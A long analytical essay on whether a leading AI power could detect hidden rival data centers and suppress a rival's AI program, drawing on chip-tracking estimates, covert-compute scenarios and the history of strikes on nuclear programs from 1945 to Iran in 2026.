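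Other methods are useful mainly for checking a site that the leader already suspects. Sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even when it is underground, but someone has to plant them nearby. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and can take them from the side, but the rival may shoot them down. Intercepting communications is of limited help, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building, and a careful operator wouldn't connect those chips to outside networks.

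### Following the chips and the people

A leader that supplies the world's chips can also look for missing ones. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips sold worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They place another 1.1 million in China and 3.4 million with other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is also enough chips for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 each.

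Smugglers work hard to keep chips out of such counts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes dealers who use foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. One reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee (2025) cites journalists who interviewed members of eight smuggling networks. Each network had evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, eight $100 million deals would come to 16,000 chips, more than enough for a site above the 10-megawatt line.

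Sales records become much less useful once the rival makes its own chips, because Huawei doesn't tell Washington where its processors go. If Huawei makes 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, as it plans, diverting 5 percent of them would fill a site with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. The leader could estimate Huawei's output by watching the factories, which are too large and complex to hide. But outsiders don't know what share of SMIC's chips work, so they couldn't tell whether 5 percent were missing or their estimate was wrong. However, Huawei's chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so a hidden site full of them would be hotter and easier to spot.

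Spies and whistleblowers can reveal what satellites can't, including what a project is for. A large project employs thousands of people, any of whom might talk, but a small site needs few staff and leaves few documents. China is also a dangerous place to recruit sources. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Beijing had broken up the CIA's network there starting in 2010, killing or imprisoning more than a dozen informants over two years.

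AI could make spying more valuable and more difficult. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will flood other sources of intelligence with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. It adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. A state that watches its citizens as closely as China does would have plenty of data for such predictions. The Institute for Progress has urged American intelligence agencies to develop and deploy ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation, which suggests that the agencies don't yet have good ones.

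If China led and the United States were hiding its AI program, China would find the search easier. American companies apply for public permits, journalists and local residents follow construction, and anyone can download satellite pictures of the biggest sites. The United States has kept military projects secret for years, but it has never had to hide an industry that depends on private investors.

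### If the rival tries to hide

The 10-megawatt limit applies to data centers whose owners don't try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state does try, outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think concealing 100,000 would be difficult, and describe the whole range as very uncertain because nobody has tested it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. That is convincing for the largest sites, which draw around a gigawatt. But a state could bury a site of 10 or 20 megawatts and release its heat through a factory or power station that already has cooling towers.

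A data center cooled by the sea doesn't need chillers or cooling towers that a satellite could photograph. The Washington Times (2025) describes China's first underwater AI computing center, which sits about 30 yards below the surface off Hainan. It reportedly supports DeepSeek-based assistants that can handle about 7,000 conversations a second. Microsoft tested the idea earlier, sinking a container with 864 servers off Scotland in 2018 and leaving it there for two years. But an underwater site needs power and data cables from the shore, and ships to lower the modules and bring them up for repair. China has publicized the Hainan center, so we can learn little from it about whether anyone could build and maintain one in secret.

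A rival could also divide its chips among many small sites that look like hospitals or warehouses. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, but *DiLoCo* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, found that eight groups of chips could train a small language model together while exchanging 500 times less data than usual. If such methods work as well for frontier models, ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do roughly the work of one site with 10,000.

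If a rival splits its program across ten sites and each has a 10 percent chance of discovery in a given year, the chance that the leader finds at least one is 65 percent in the first year and 96 percent within three. The leader might find only a tenth of the program, but the staff and suppliers of one site could lead it to others. Hiding a program for decades is therefore like suppressing one for decades, in that the state attempting it has to succeed every year.

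### How much a hidden site could do

At 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers (989 trillion operations a second), 10,000 H100s running for a year would perform:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. In a year, a site at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect could therefore perform six times as many operations as GPT-4's training required, or about a quarter as many as Grok 4's. With 8-bit numbers, which most frontier developers now use, it could perform up to twice as many.

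Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a hidden site needs. Suppose a capability the leader wants to deny its rival requires 100,000 H100-equivalents today, a cluster that would be hard to hide. The table shows when fewer chips would be enough for the same capability if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year, the two estimates for language models given earlier.

| H100-equivalents needed | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
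|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

To keep up, the leader would have to cut the size of the smallest site it can find by 90% every 15 to 25 months. Better satellites won't achieve that, because a building with 1,000 chips has the same equipment on its roof as a hotel. The gains may well slow, and many of them help large clusters more than small ones, so the lower rows of the table are less certain than the first. But a policy of permanent exclusion would fail whether the leader lost track of the rival's chips in year four or year six.

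A rival state with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden chips could run relatively few copies of its AI model. It couldn't sell access without revealing that the model exists, so it would have to pay for everything itself. But a model that finds flaws in other countries' software could be valuable even with only a few hundred copies running.

### The covert program in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, comes with one of the most detailed public estimates of how large a covert AI program could get. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the aim as gaining time to get the world ready for superintelligence.

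A supplement to the scenario puts the amount of compute China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation at 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with 80 percent confidence. This assumes that China began a year before the agreement and that both governments did their jobs well. On this estimate, the two governments would account for roughly 99 percent of the world's chips.

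The scenario projects that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so one percent would be 2 million. Its median estimate for the covert program is about 1.5 million, though the story uses 500,000. About half the world's compute goes into AI research, so a program with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have one two-hundredth as much as everyone else's research combined. The scenario therefore projects that the program would advance very slowly. That pace would be slow only by 2029 standards, since 500,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about a month.

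The covert program would also learn of new algorithms developed elsewhere, since the proposed agreement makes AI research public and ideas are hard to contain anyway. The proposal therefore calls for AI to improve mainly through additional chips, which a hidden program can't easily get, and for both governments to hold back progress in algorithms. A leader suppressing an unwilling rival couldn't rely on this, because the rival would have no reason to hold back its own researchers. If efficiency kept improving three to six times a year, then after about three to five years a covert program could do with the same chips what would have taken two hundred times its compute at the start.

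Members of the team that wrote the scenario had different intuitions about covert programs, and the team remains substantially uncertain. They think someone would very likely discover a program of 500,000 chips eventually, but they are less sure of that than of the other safeguards in the scenario. By 2040 in the scenario, reliable lie detectors and new ways of verifying what chips are doing have made hiding a program nearly impossible. Neither technology exists yet in a form that governments could depend on.

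These estimates are too favorable to a leader that is suppressing its rival, because they assume an agreement. In *AI 2040*, China declares its chips and admits inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten also write about enforcing a treaty, and the measures they trust most are inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside every data center. A suppressed rival would refuse both, and it wouldn't declare its chips either. Without a treaty, an undeclared data center would no longer be proof of cheating, because the rival wouldn't have agreed to declare any. The leader would have to rely on satellites, theft and spies, and the smallest site it could reliably find would probably be larger than under a treaty.

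### What are the chips doing?

A rival could train a forbidden model in a large commercial data center that everyone knows about, using the same chips that serve shoppers and office workers, so it may not need to hide its buildings. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a data center, or how much of it, because the contracts are secret.

Outsiders already know a good deal about China's construction of AI infrastructure. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified more planned computing capacity than the official targets called for. It also found that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. Strider sells such intelligence, so it benefits if the threat seems serious. More fundamentally, an organization's ties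 don't show what its computers are used for.

Training does leave some traces. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power draw swings up and down. Someone with access to grid measurements might recognize the pattern. But some operators already smooth these swings with batteries to protect the grid. Reinforcement learning is also harder to tell apart from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers in both cases.

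A leading power could know where a rival's AI program is, who owns it and which chips it uses, and still misjudge what it can produce. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). R1 reportedly surprised senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though DeepSeek had published weeks earlier how many chips it used to train the underlying model, V3. They were surprised because they had been judging Chinese progress largely by its hardware.

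Arnold argues against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction on the grounds that a state can time its sabotage of a rival's AI program only if it knows how close the rival is to superintelligence. He argues that chips and data centers are misleading guides, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much. Progress may also come in bursts, so a lab could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts have understood the first reports.

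He also thinks there are too many places to watch. At least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites, and China has several such labs. Chinese labs publish more of their models, which helps outsiders, but Arnold expects them to be harder to infiltrate than American ones. Spying could also make matters worse, because an agent who reports on a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival can't tell which the agent came to do. Either side might also spread false information to seem less advanced than it is.

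Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their strategy. They add that most forecasts allow months or years between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. They say security at most labs is so lax that a capable state can find out what it wants to know. Better verification, such as confirming where chips are and letting AI systems inspect data centers, could come later, once the threat of sabotage has given both sides a reason to accept it.

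This reply is reasonable as a defense of deterrence, since a threat that only might work can still deter a state. But it doesn't help a leader that wants to exclude its rival for good. That leader can't count on the rival to consent to verification, and it must detect every dangerous project, including those that come after labs have fixed their security. The point about lax security also applies most strongly to American labs, so it supports China's ability to observe American projects more than the reverse.

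*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that nuclear deterrence has a further advantage over AI deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and both sides know this. The warning sign for dangerous AI would be more like a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, deciding that an attack might have begun. Two competent analysts looking at the same data center could give a government opposite advice.

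### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate method of finding hidden sites would produce mostly false alarms, because ordinary buildings far outnumber secret data centers. Suppose a rival has 10,000 buildings that could hold a covert site, and ten of them do. Suppose also that the leader's method detects 90 percent of the real sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other buildings. It would find nine of the ten sites but also flag about 200 hospitals, warehouses and factories, so only about 4 percent of its alarms would be real.

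The numbers are invented, but real searches have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centers Clymer's classifier recognized, but not how often it mistook something else for one, so nobody can say how many of its alarms would be worth acting on. They also cite a survey which found a cooling tower at only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below a certain size. The country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3 percent is still more than 150,000, though most of those towers are smaller than a data center would need.

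A second, independent check removes most of the false alarms. If the leader checks its 209 suspects with another equally accurate method, such as stolen power records, about eight real sites and four false ones remain, so two thirds of the alarms are now correct. But the leader has now missed two of the ten real sites instead of one, and each further check will miss more. The two methods also have to fail for different reasons. If the rival puts its chips in an aluminum smelter, the smelter would account for both the heat and the electricity use, so the second check adds almost nothing.

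How many errors a leader can accept depends on how it responds to a suspected site. Checking all 209 buildings with spies or another satellite would take only time and money. Bombing them is riskier, because even the better list includes four sites flagged by mistake, and Arnold warns that an attack based on such a mistake could start a wider conflict. He imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. States have made comparable mistakes about nuclear programs, even with far more inspection than a suppressed rival would allow.

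The rival can also create false alarms by putting chillers and generators beside empty warehouses. Cooling equipment for 10 megawatts costs far less than 10,000 H100s, which cost several hundred million dollars, so a state could afford several decoys for every real site. An infrared satellite would soon expose a decoy that stayed cold, so the rival would also have to heat its decoys.

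## What happened when states tried to stop rivals' nuclear programs?

Governments have tried to stop other countries' nuclear weapons programs since 1942. They have bought up uranium, sabotaged factories, threatened war and bombed reactors, so the nuclear record covers most of what a leading AI power might try. It is also the closest evidence we have about how a rival behaves after an attack. In several of the most important cases, however, the stronger state considered attacking but decided against it.

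### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

American officials first tried to preserve their nuclear lead by controlling uranium ore, a scarce input. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, arranged with Britain to buy up ore around the world. He believed the Soviet Union had little good ore and might need twenty years to build a bomb. But Soviet geologists found more uranium in Central Asia, and the Soviets also got ore from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, sent them detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it.

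Some people wanted to use force. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if a country that wasn't a firm ally began making atomic weapons, the United States should destroy its ability to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

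The United States had a limited ability to launch a nuclear attack while it was the only country with atomic bombs. It had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Assembling a bomb took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 bombers could carry one. In 1949 a military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial output by 30 to 40 percent, but would neither force a surrender nor keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

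Washington also didn't know how much time it had. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. It repeated this forecast on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested one. A strike planned for just before the most likely date would have come almost four years after the test.

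Nobody tried preventive war, so we can't conclude that it would have failed. But for most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States didn't have the weapons or the intelligence to exploit it, and by the time it had several hundred bombs, the Soviet Union had some too. A state that gets a powerful new AI system first could have the same problem if it takes a few years to build enough data centers, weapons and plans around the system.

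### China's bomb

By the early 1960s the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, as well as spy planes and satellites. China, the next country working on a bomb, was much weaker than the Soviet Union. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously American officials considered attacking China's program. President Kennedy wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese sites, since there were only a couple of them.

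In April 1963 the heads of the US armed forces sent civilian officials a list of ways to pressure China, including sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks, an invasion by Taiwan's forces and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But Curtis LeMay, the air force general who signed the covering memo, called open military force unrealistic. He warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted alone, and that a government forced to sign a nuclear test ban might not comply with it. He thought the chances of success would be much better with Soviet approval.

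American officials kept asking the Soviet Union for help in stopping China's nuclear program. Kennedy raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in 1961. His national security adviser raised it with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, and an American envoy raised it with Khrushchev again that July. Khrushchev answered that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. He disliked Mao's government by then, but he couldn't easily join the Americans in attacking another communist state.

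Taiwan was more willing, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed that the United States fly Taiwanese commandos to the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a place as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. The US military finished a plan for conventional bombing in December, but it required so many flights that the Joint Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

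The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, in April 1964. He estimated that an attack on China's nuclear sites would delay its program by "perhaps four or five years", and that China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defenses. He also warned that American intelligence might have missed some of the sites, and that China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. In an earlier study, Johnson had questioned the reason for attacking. He argued that China would be so much weaker than the United States that having a few bombs would make it cautious, and that the bombs wouldn't change the balance of power in Asia.

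He was right to worry about the intelligence. A country can make a bomb from plutonium, which it produces in a reactor, or from highly enriched uranium. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou, but the site was a uranium processing plant. They also thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had been producing bomb-grade uranium since January 1964. Satellites photographed a test tower in the western desert that August, but an official estimate still put the test after the end of the year because China supposedly lacked the material.

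On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that letting China test was better than attacking without provocation. He was running for reelection as the peace candidate, and he wanted to keep the war in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. The Soviet ambassador turned down another American approach on September 25, and China tested a uranium bomb on October 16.

A raid that summer would probably have done less than Robert Johnson expected, because China had already made the material for its first test. An attack in 1961 or 1962 would have been more effective, but the Americans knew even less then about which sites to target.

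### The Soviet threats of 1969

In 1969, the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists this among the few occasions when a state seriously considered attacking a country that already had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. Moscow also let hints appear in the press.

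The Soviet threats frightened Chinese leaders into agreeing to border talks and leaving Beijing in October. But China didn't slow its nuclear program, which would protect it from later threats. In a single week in late September, it conducted its first underground nuclear test and exploded a hydrogen bomb of about three megatons. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was bluffing.

### Iraq, 1980 to 2003

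The best-known attack on a nuclear program took place on June 7, 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Iranian planes had bombed it the previous September, causing only minor damage. According to Fuhrmann, the Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would otherwise have produced several bombs and used them on Israel.

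Whether the raid helped is still disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied the Iraqi program, found that it lacked direction before 1981 and that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material while French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. In her account, the attack persuaded Iraqi leaders to start a secret and much more determined effort to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the program's staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Some of his other claims proved unreliable, but the program certainly grew, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

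Amos Yadlin, who flew on the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, takes the opposite view. He wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programs "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best, because it leaves out everything Iraq did in the 1980s.

A better argument for the raid than Yadlin's is that it may have closed off a faster route to a bomb. If Osirak had survived, Iraq might have expelled the inspectors at some point and used the reactor to make plutonium, though we cannot know what Iraq would have done or what France would have allowed. Iraq instead tried to enrich uranium in secret, which is slow and difficult, and this is partly why it had no bomb ten years later. But the raid may also have made Iraq try much harder on this slower route.

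During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but a lot of the bombs missed, and some facilities escaped because the Americans didn't know where they were or that they existed. One of them, an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, was still largely intact when American missiles hit it in 1993. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq again in December 1998, though Fuhrmann thinks only one of their targets was related to nuclear weapons.

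UN inspectors did more than any of these attacks. After the 1991 war they found and dismantled Iraq's secret program, and when the United States invaded in 2003, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted it. But Iraq let the inspectors in only because it had lost a war, and even then it obstructed them for years.

### Syria, 2007

Israel's other surprise attack comes closest to complete success. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the east of the country. The reactor had not yet started operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had been there. It didn't retaliate, few governments complained, and nobody has reported a serious attempt to rebuild.

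President George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request for the United States to bomb Syria's reactor. He thought the strike would be easy militarily but that attacking a country without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel's own raid caused very little blowback. Syria had only one reactor and depended on foreigners to build it, so a single raid destroyed nearly the whole program. Syria was also fighting a civil war from 2011, so it is hard to know how long the raid alone would have held the program back.

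### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had a much larger nuclear program than Syria and far more capacity to rebuild it. It had already recovered from Stuxnet when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 22 with bombs designed to reach underground plants. President Trump said the program had been "obliterated". According to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the twelve days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged all the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well.

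Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent that weapons normally use. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In its latest report, from November 13, 2026, the agency said it still can't verify where this material is or what condition it is in. It also can't account for 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

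Rafael Grossi, the director of the UN's nuclear agency, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that Iran's highly enriched uranium had not moved since the first attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. If that impression is right, the bombing didn't destroy the uranium, though it may have made it hard for Iran to reach.

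Isfahan may also contain an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it to the agency on June 12, 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, when the war began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network, but the agency says it doesn't know the exact location or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail.

Before Israel and the United States first attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. Afterward Iran let them into some undamaged facilities for a while, but not the bombed ones. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first campaign, and again hit nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors have lately been able to visit only the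 Bushehr nuclear power station, in September. The heaviest fighting ended in April without an agreement on inspections. Iran now argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. The United States is offering $20 million for information about the program.

Iran probably can't enrich uranium on nearly the scale it could in early 2025. But its opponents now know less about its program. They knew the size of its stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram then, and are now advertising for informants. American and Israeli intelligence may know more than the inspectors do. Still, Iran would have a better chance of finishing a bomb in a small hidden plant before anyone noticed than it had when inspectors came every day.

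### North Korea and the price of an attack

North Korea deterred a much stronger enemy before it had tested a nuclear weapon. In the early 1990s, inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants, and North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty banning it from making nuclear weapons. The United States prepared to bomb the main site, Yongbyon. William Perry, the defense secretary, later said the administration was "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

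The obstacle to using force against North Korea was that its artillery could reach Seoul, South Korea's capital. The American commander in Korea warned that a war could kill as many as a million people. There was little doubt that North Korea would lose, but it could do intolerable damage first. In October 1994, the United States and North Korea agreed that the North would freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

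North Korea's freeze lasted until 2002, longer than the delay Robert Johnson had expected from an attack on China. It didn't end the program either, because North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment. The country tested a bomb in 2006, now has several dozen warheads, and is building missiles to carry them to the United States.

The fear of retaliation doesn't always stop an attacker. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined attacks that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000, and found that neither likely retaliation nor foreign condemnation had much effect. States accepted serious harm to themselves if they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. But many of these attacks took place during wars, when the two sides were already bombing each other and one more raid added little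 risk. Fuhrmann himself says that the expected military consequences helped to dissuade Washington from attacking China and North Korea. A frightened state may not be deterred by ordinary reprisals, but it is deterred when it would probably lose an ally's capital.

### What Kreps and Fuhrmann found

The most systematic study of whether these attacks work is *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), by the same two political scientists. They looked for every case since 1941 in which a state had used force against facilities linked to a weapons program in order to delay it, and examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Some were surprise attacks in peacetime, and others were raids during the Second World War, the Iran-Iraq War and the Gulf War. To judge the delay, Kreps and Fuhrmann considered both the physical damage and indirect effects, such as whether foreign suppliers withdrew.

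Research on past attacks found that those made in peacetime delayed the target's nuclear program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. An attack is hardest to justify under international law at that stage, so the attacks most likely to work are also the most likely to be condemned.

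The peacetime result rests on very little evidence. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012), a shorter article, counts just two peacetime attacks, on Osirak and on Syria, and experts still disagree about Osirak. The sample also leaves out the hardest targets. China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 aren't among the 16 because the United States decided not to attack them. If states mostly attack programs they think they can destroy, the average result will be better than a leading power could expect against a strong rival.

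The Iranian war is a rough test of the 2012 paper's predictions. The paper described an attack on Iran as unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. In 2024 the two countries fired missiles at each other, and the following year Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The paper also predicted that an attack would achieve less than earlier attacks on nuclear programs had, because Iran had spread out its program, might have hidden sites, and had enough experts to rebuild without foreign help. It is too early to say how fast Iran will rebuild, but the missing uranium and the unvisited plant at Isfahan are the kind of problem the paper described.

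### Who gets attacked, and how often

| Program | Years of attacks | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| German heavy water, in occupied Norway | 1942 to 1944 | The bombing of November 1943 cost a few months, and the Allies attacked again |
| Iraq | 1980, 1981, 1991, 1993, 1998 | A larger secret program after 1981, which inspectors dismantled after the 1991 war |
| Syria | 2007 | No known attempt to rebuild |
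| Iran, Bushehr power plant | 1984 to 1987 | Iraq damaged the unfinished plant in several raids, and Russia later completed it |
| Iran, enrichment and related sites | 2025, 2026 | Heavy damage to enrichment plants, a missing stockpile and a second war within a year |

Every attacker hit a state that was weaker or that it was already fighting. In Fuhrmann's survey, no democracy had its own nuclear program attacked while it lacked nuclear weapons, though several built or considered building them. The only attack he lists on a country that already had the bomb is Iraq's attempt to hit Israel's Dimona reactor with missiles in 1991, which landed nowhere near it. Other governments came close to attacking but stopped. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Pakistan went on to test nuclear weapons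 in 1998.

Attacks usually had to be repeated, with Syria as the main exception, so permanent suppression would usually have required a long series of them. If each attack on China had gained the four or five years that Robert Johnson hoped for, keeping it from getting the bomb between 1964 and 2026 would have taken 12 to 15 rounds of bombing, each against a program deeper underground and better defended than the last. A leader might keep this up against a country like Syria, but it is hard to imagine any American president inheriting such a campaign against China and ordering the twelfth round.

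South Korea and Taiwan permanently gave up their nuclear weapons programs after heavy American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s. Both depended on the United States for their defense. Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection, and losing it would have been worse for them than going without a bomb. The United States has nothing comparable to withhold from China, so these cases are better evidence of how it might restrain an ally's AI program than a rival's.

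### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most obvious difference from the nuclear cases is that China already has nuclear weapons. It had none in 1964, when the Johnson administration judged an attack too risky, and it now has several hundred warheads. A leading China would face the same problem if it considered bombing American data centers. Either country would be attacking a nuclear-armed state to stop its program, which has almost no precedent in the nuclear record, and the few governments that considered doing so backed away.

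AI also has far more civilian uses than uranium enrichment. An enrichment plant employs a few thousand people and makes nothing that a household buys, while a large data center may serve banks, hospitals and millions of ordinary customers. Osirak and Bushehr were attacked even though both were officially for peaceful purposes, but losing them did little harm to the rest of the Iraqi and Iranian economies. A state that lost its main data centers would have much more reason to retaliate. It would also have more reason to rebuild, because the new data centers would earn money, whereas Iran and North Korea had to pay for their nuclear programs out of poor economies.

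Bombs and sabotage can deprive a state of its nuclear material. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium took years to make, and if Iran lost them, it would have to start enriching again from the beginning. But an AI developer can keep copies of its model weights in ten cities. If the data center where it trained the model is destroyed and one copy survives, the developer loses the building and the chips but keeps the trained model. Designs for bombs and centrifuges can also be copied, and they have spread from country to country, as the Soviet case shows. But a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, whereas stolen or surviving weights need only ordinary AI chips to run.

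A delay has different effects in AI than in nuclear weapons because AI progresses faster. The amount of uranium a bomb needs depends mostly on physics and hasn't fallen much in decades, so a country that loses its enrichment plant has to replace most of what it lost. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a rival that rebuilds its AI program after four years needs only 1/81 of the original compute to reach the same capability. Keeping a rival from reaching that capability permanently is therefore harder than keeping a country from getting the bomb. But four years is an enormous lead in AI. The United States gained little from having more bombs once the Soviet Union had enough to retaliate, whereas a leader in AI might use those four years to build something that makes the rival's original target irrelevant.

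The leading AI power would also have trouble knowing when it was too late to attack. A nuclear test shakes the ground and releases particles that aircraft can collect, so after October 16, 1964, everyone knew that China had the bomb. Inspectors can also judge how close a country is to a bomb by how many kilograms of enriched uranium it has. AI has no equivalent test or agreed measure, so a government could go on planning an attack long after its rival had the capability, as the CIA's analysts would have done in September 1949.

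A leading AI power could make bombing and export controls more effective by combining them. Iraq and Syria never rebuilt the reactors bombed at Osirak and al-Kibar, partly because they couldn't build another by themselves and France refused to replace the one it had supplied to Iraq. A Chinese lab that lost its Nvidia chips would be in a similar position if export controls held. If an attack destroyed a million H100-equivalents, replacing them with Chinese chips would take more than two and a half years at Huawei's planned 2026 rate of about 380,000 H100-equivalents a year, or a little under two years if output doubled every year.

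But this advantage shrinks as China's own chip industry grows. In 2007, Syria couldn't build a reactor itself or find another supplier. China already makes AI chips, trains its own engineers and has several companies that could take over from one that lost its data centers, so it looks much more like Iran, and is far richer than Iran. If the effects of an attack last because the rival depends on foreign suppliers, a leader would do best to strike early, while the rival still needs imported chips and before anyone can show that its AI is dangerous.

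## Could a leader attack or threaten data centers without a wider war?

States have bombed nuclear plants since the Second World War, but nobody is known to have attacked a giant cloud company's data centers until 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone came down near a third in Bahrain, damaging it. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

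### What the drones did

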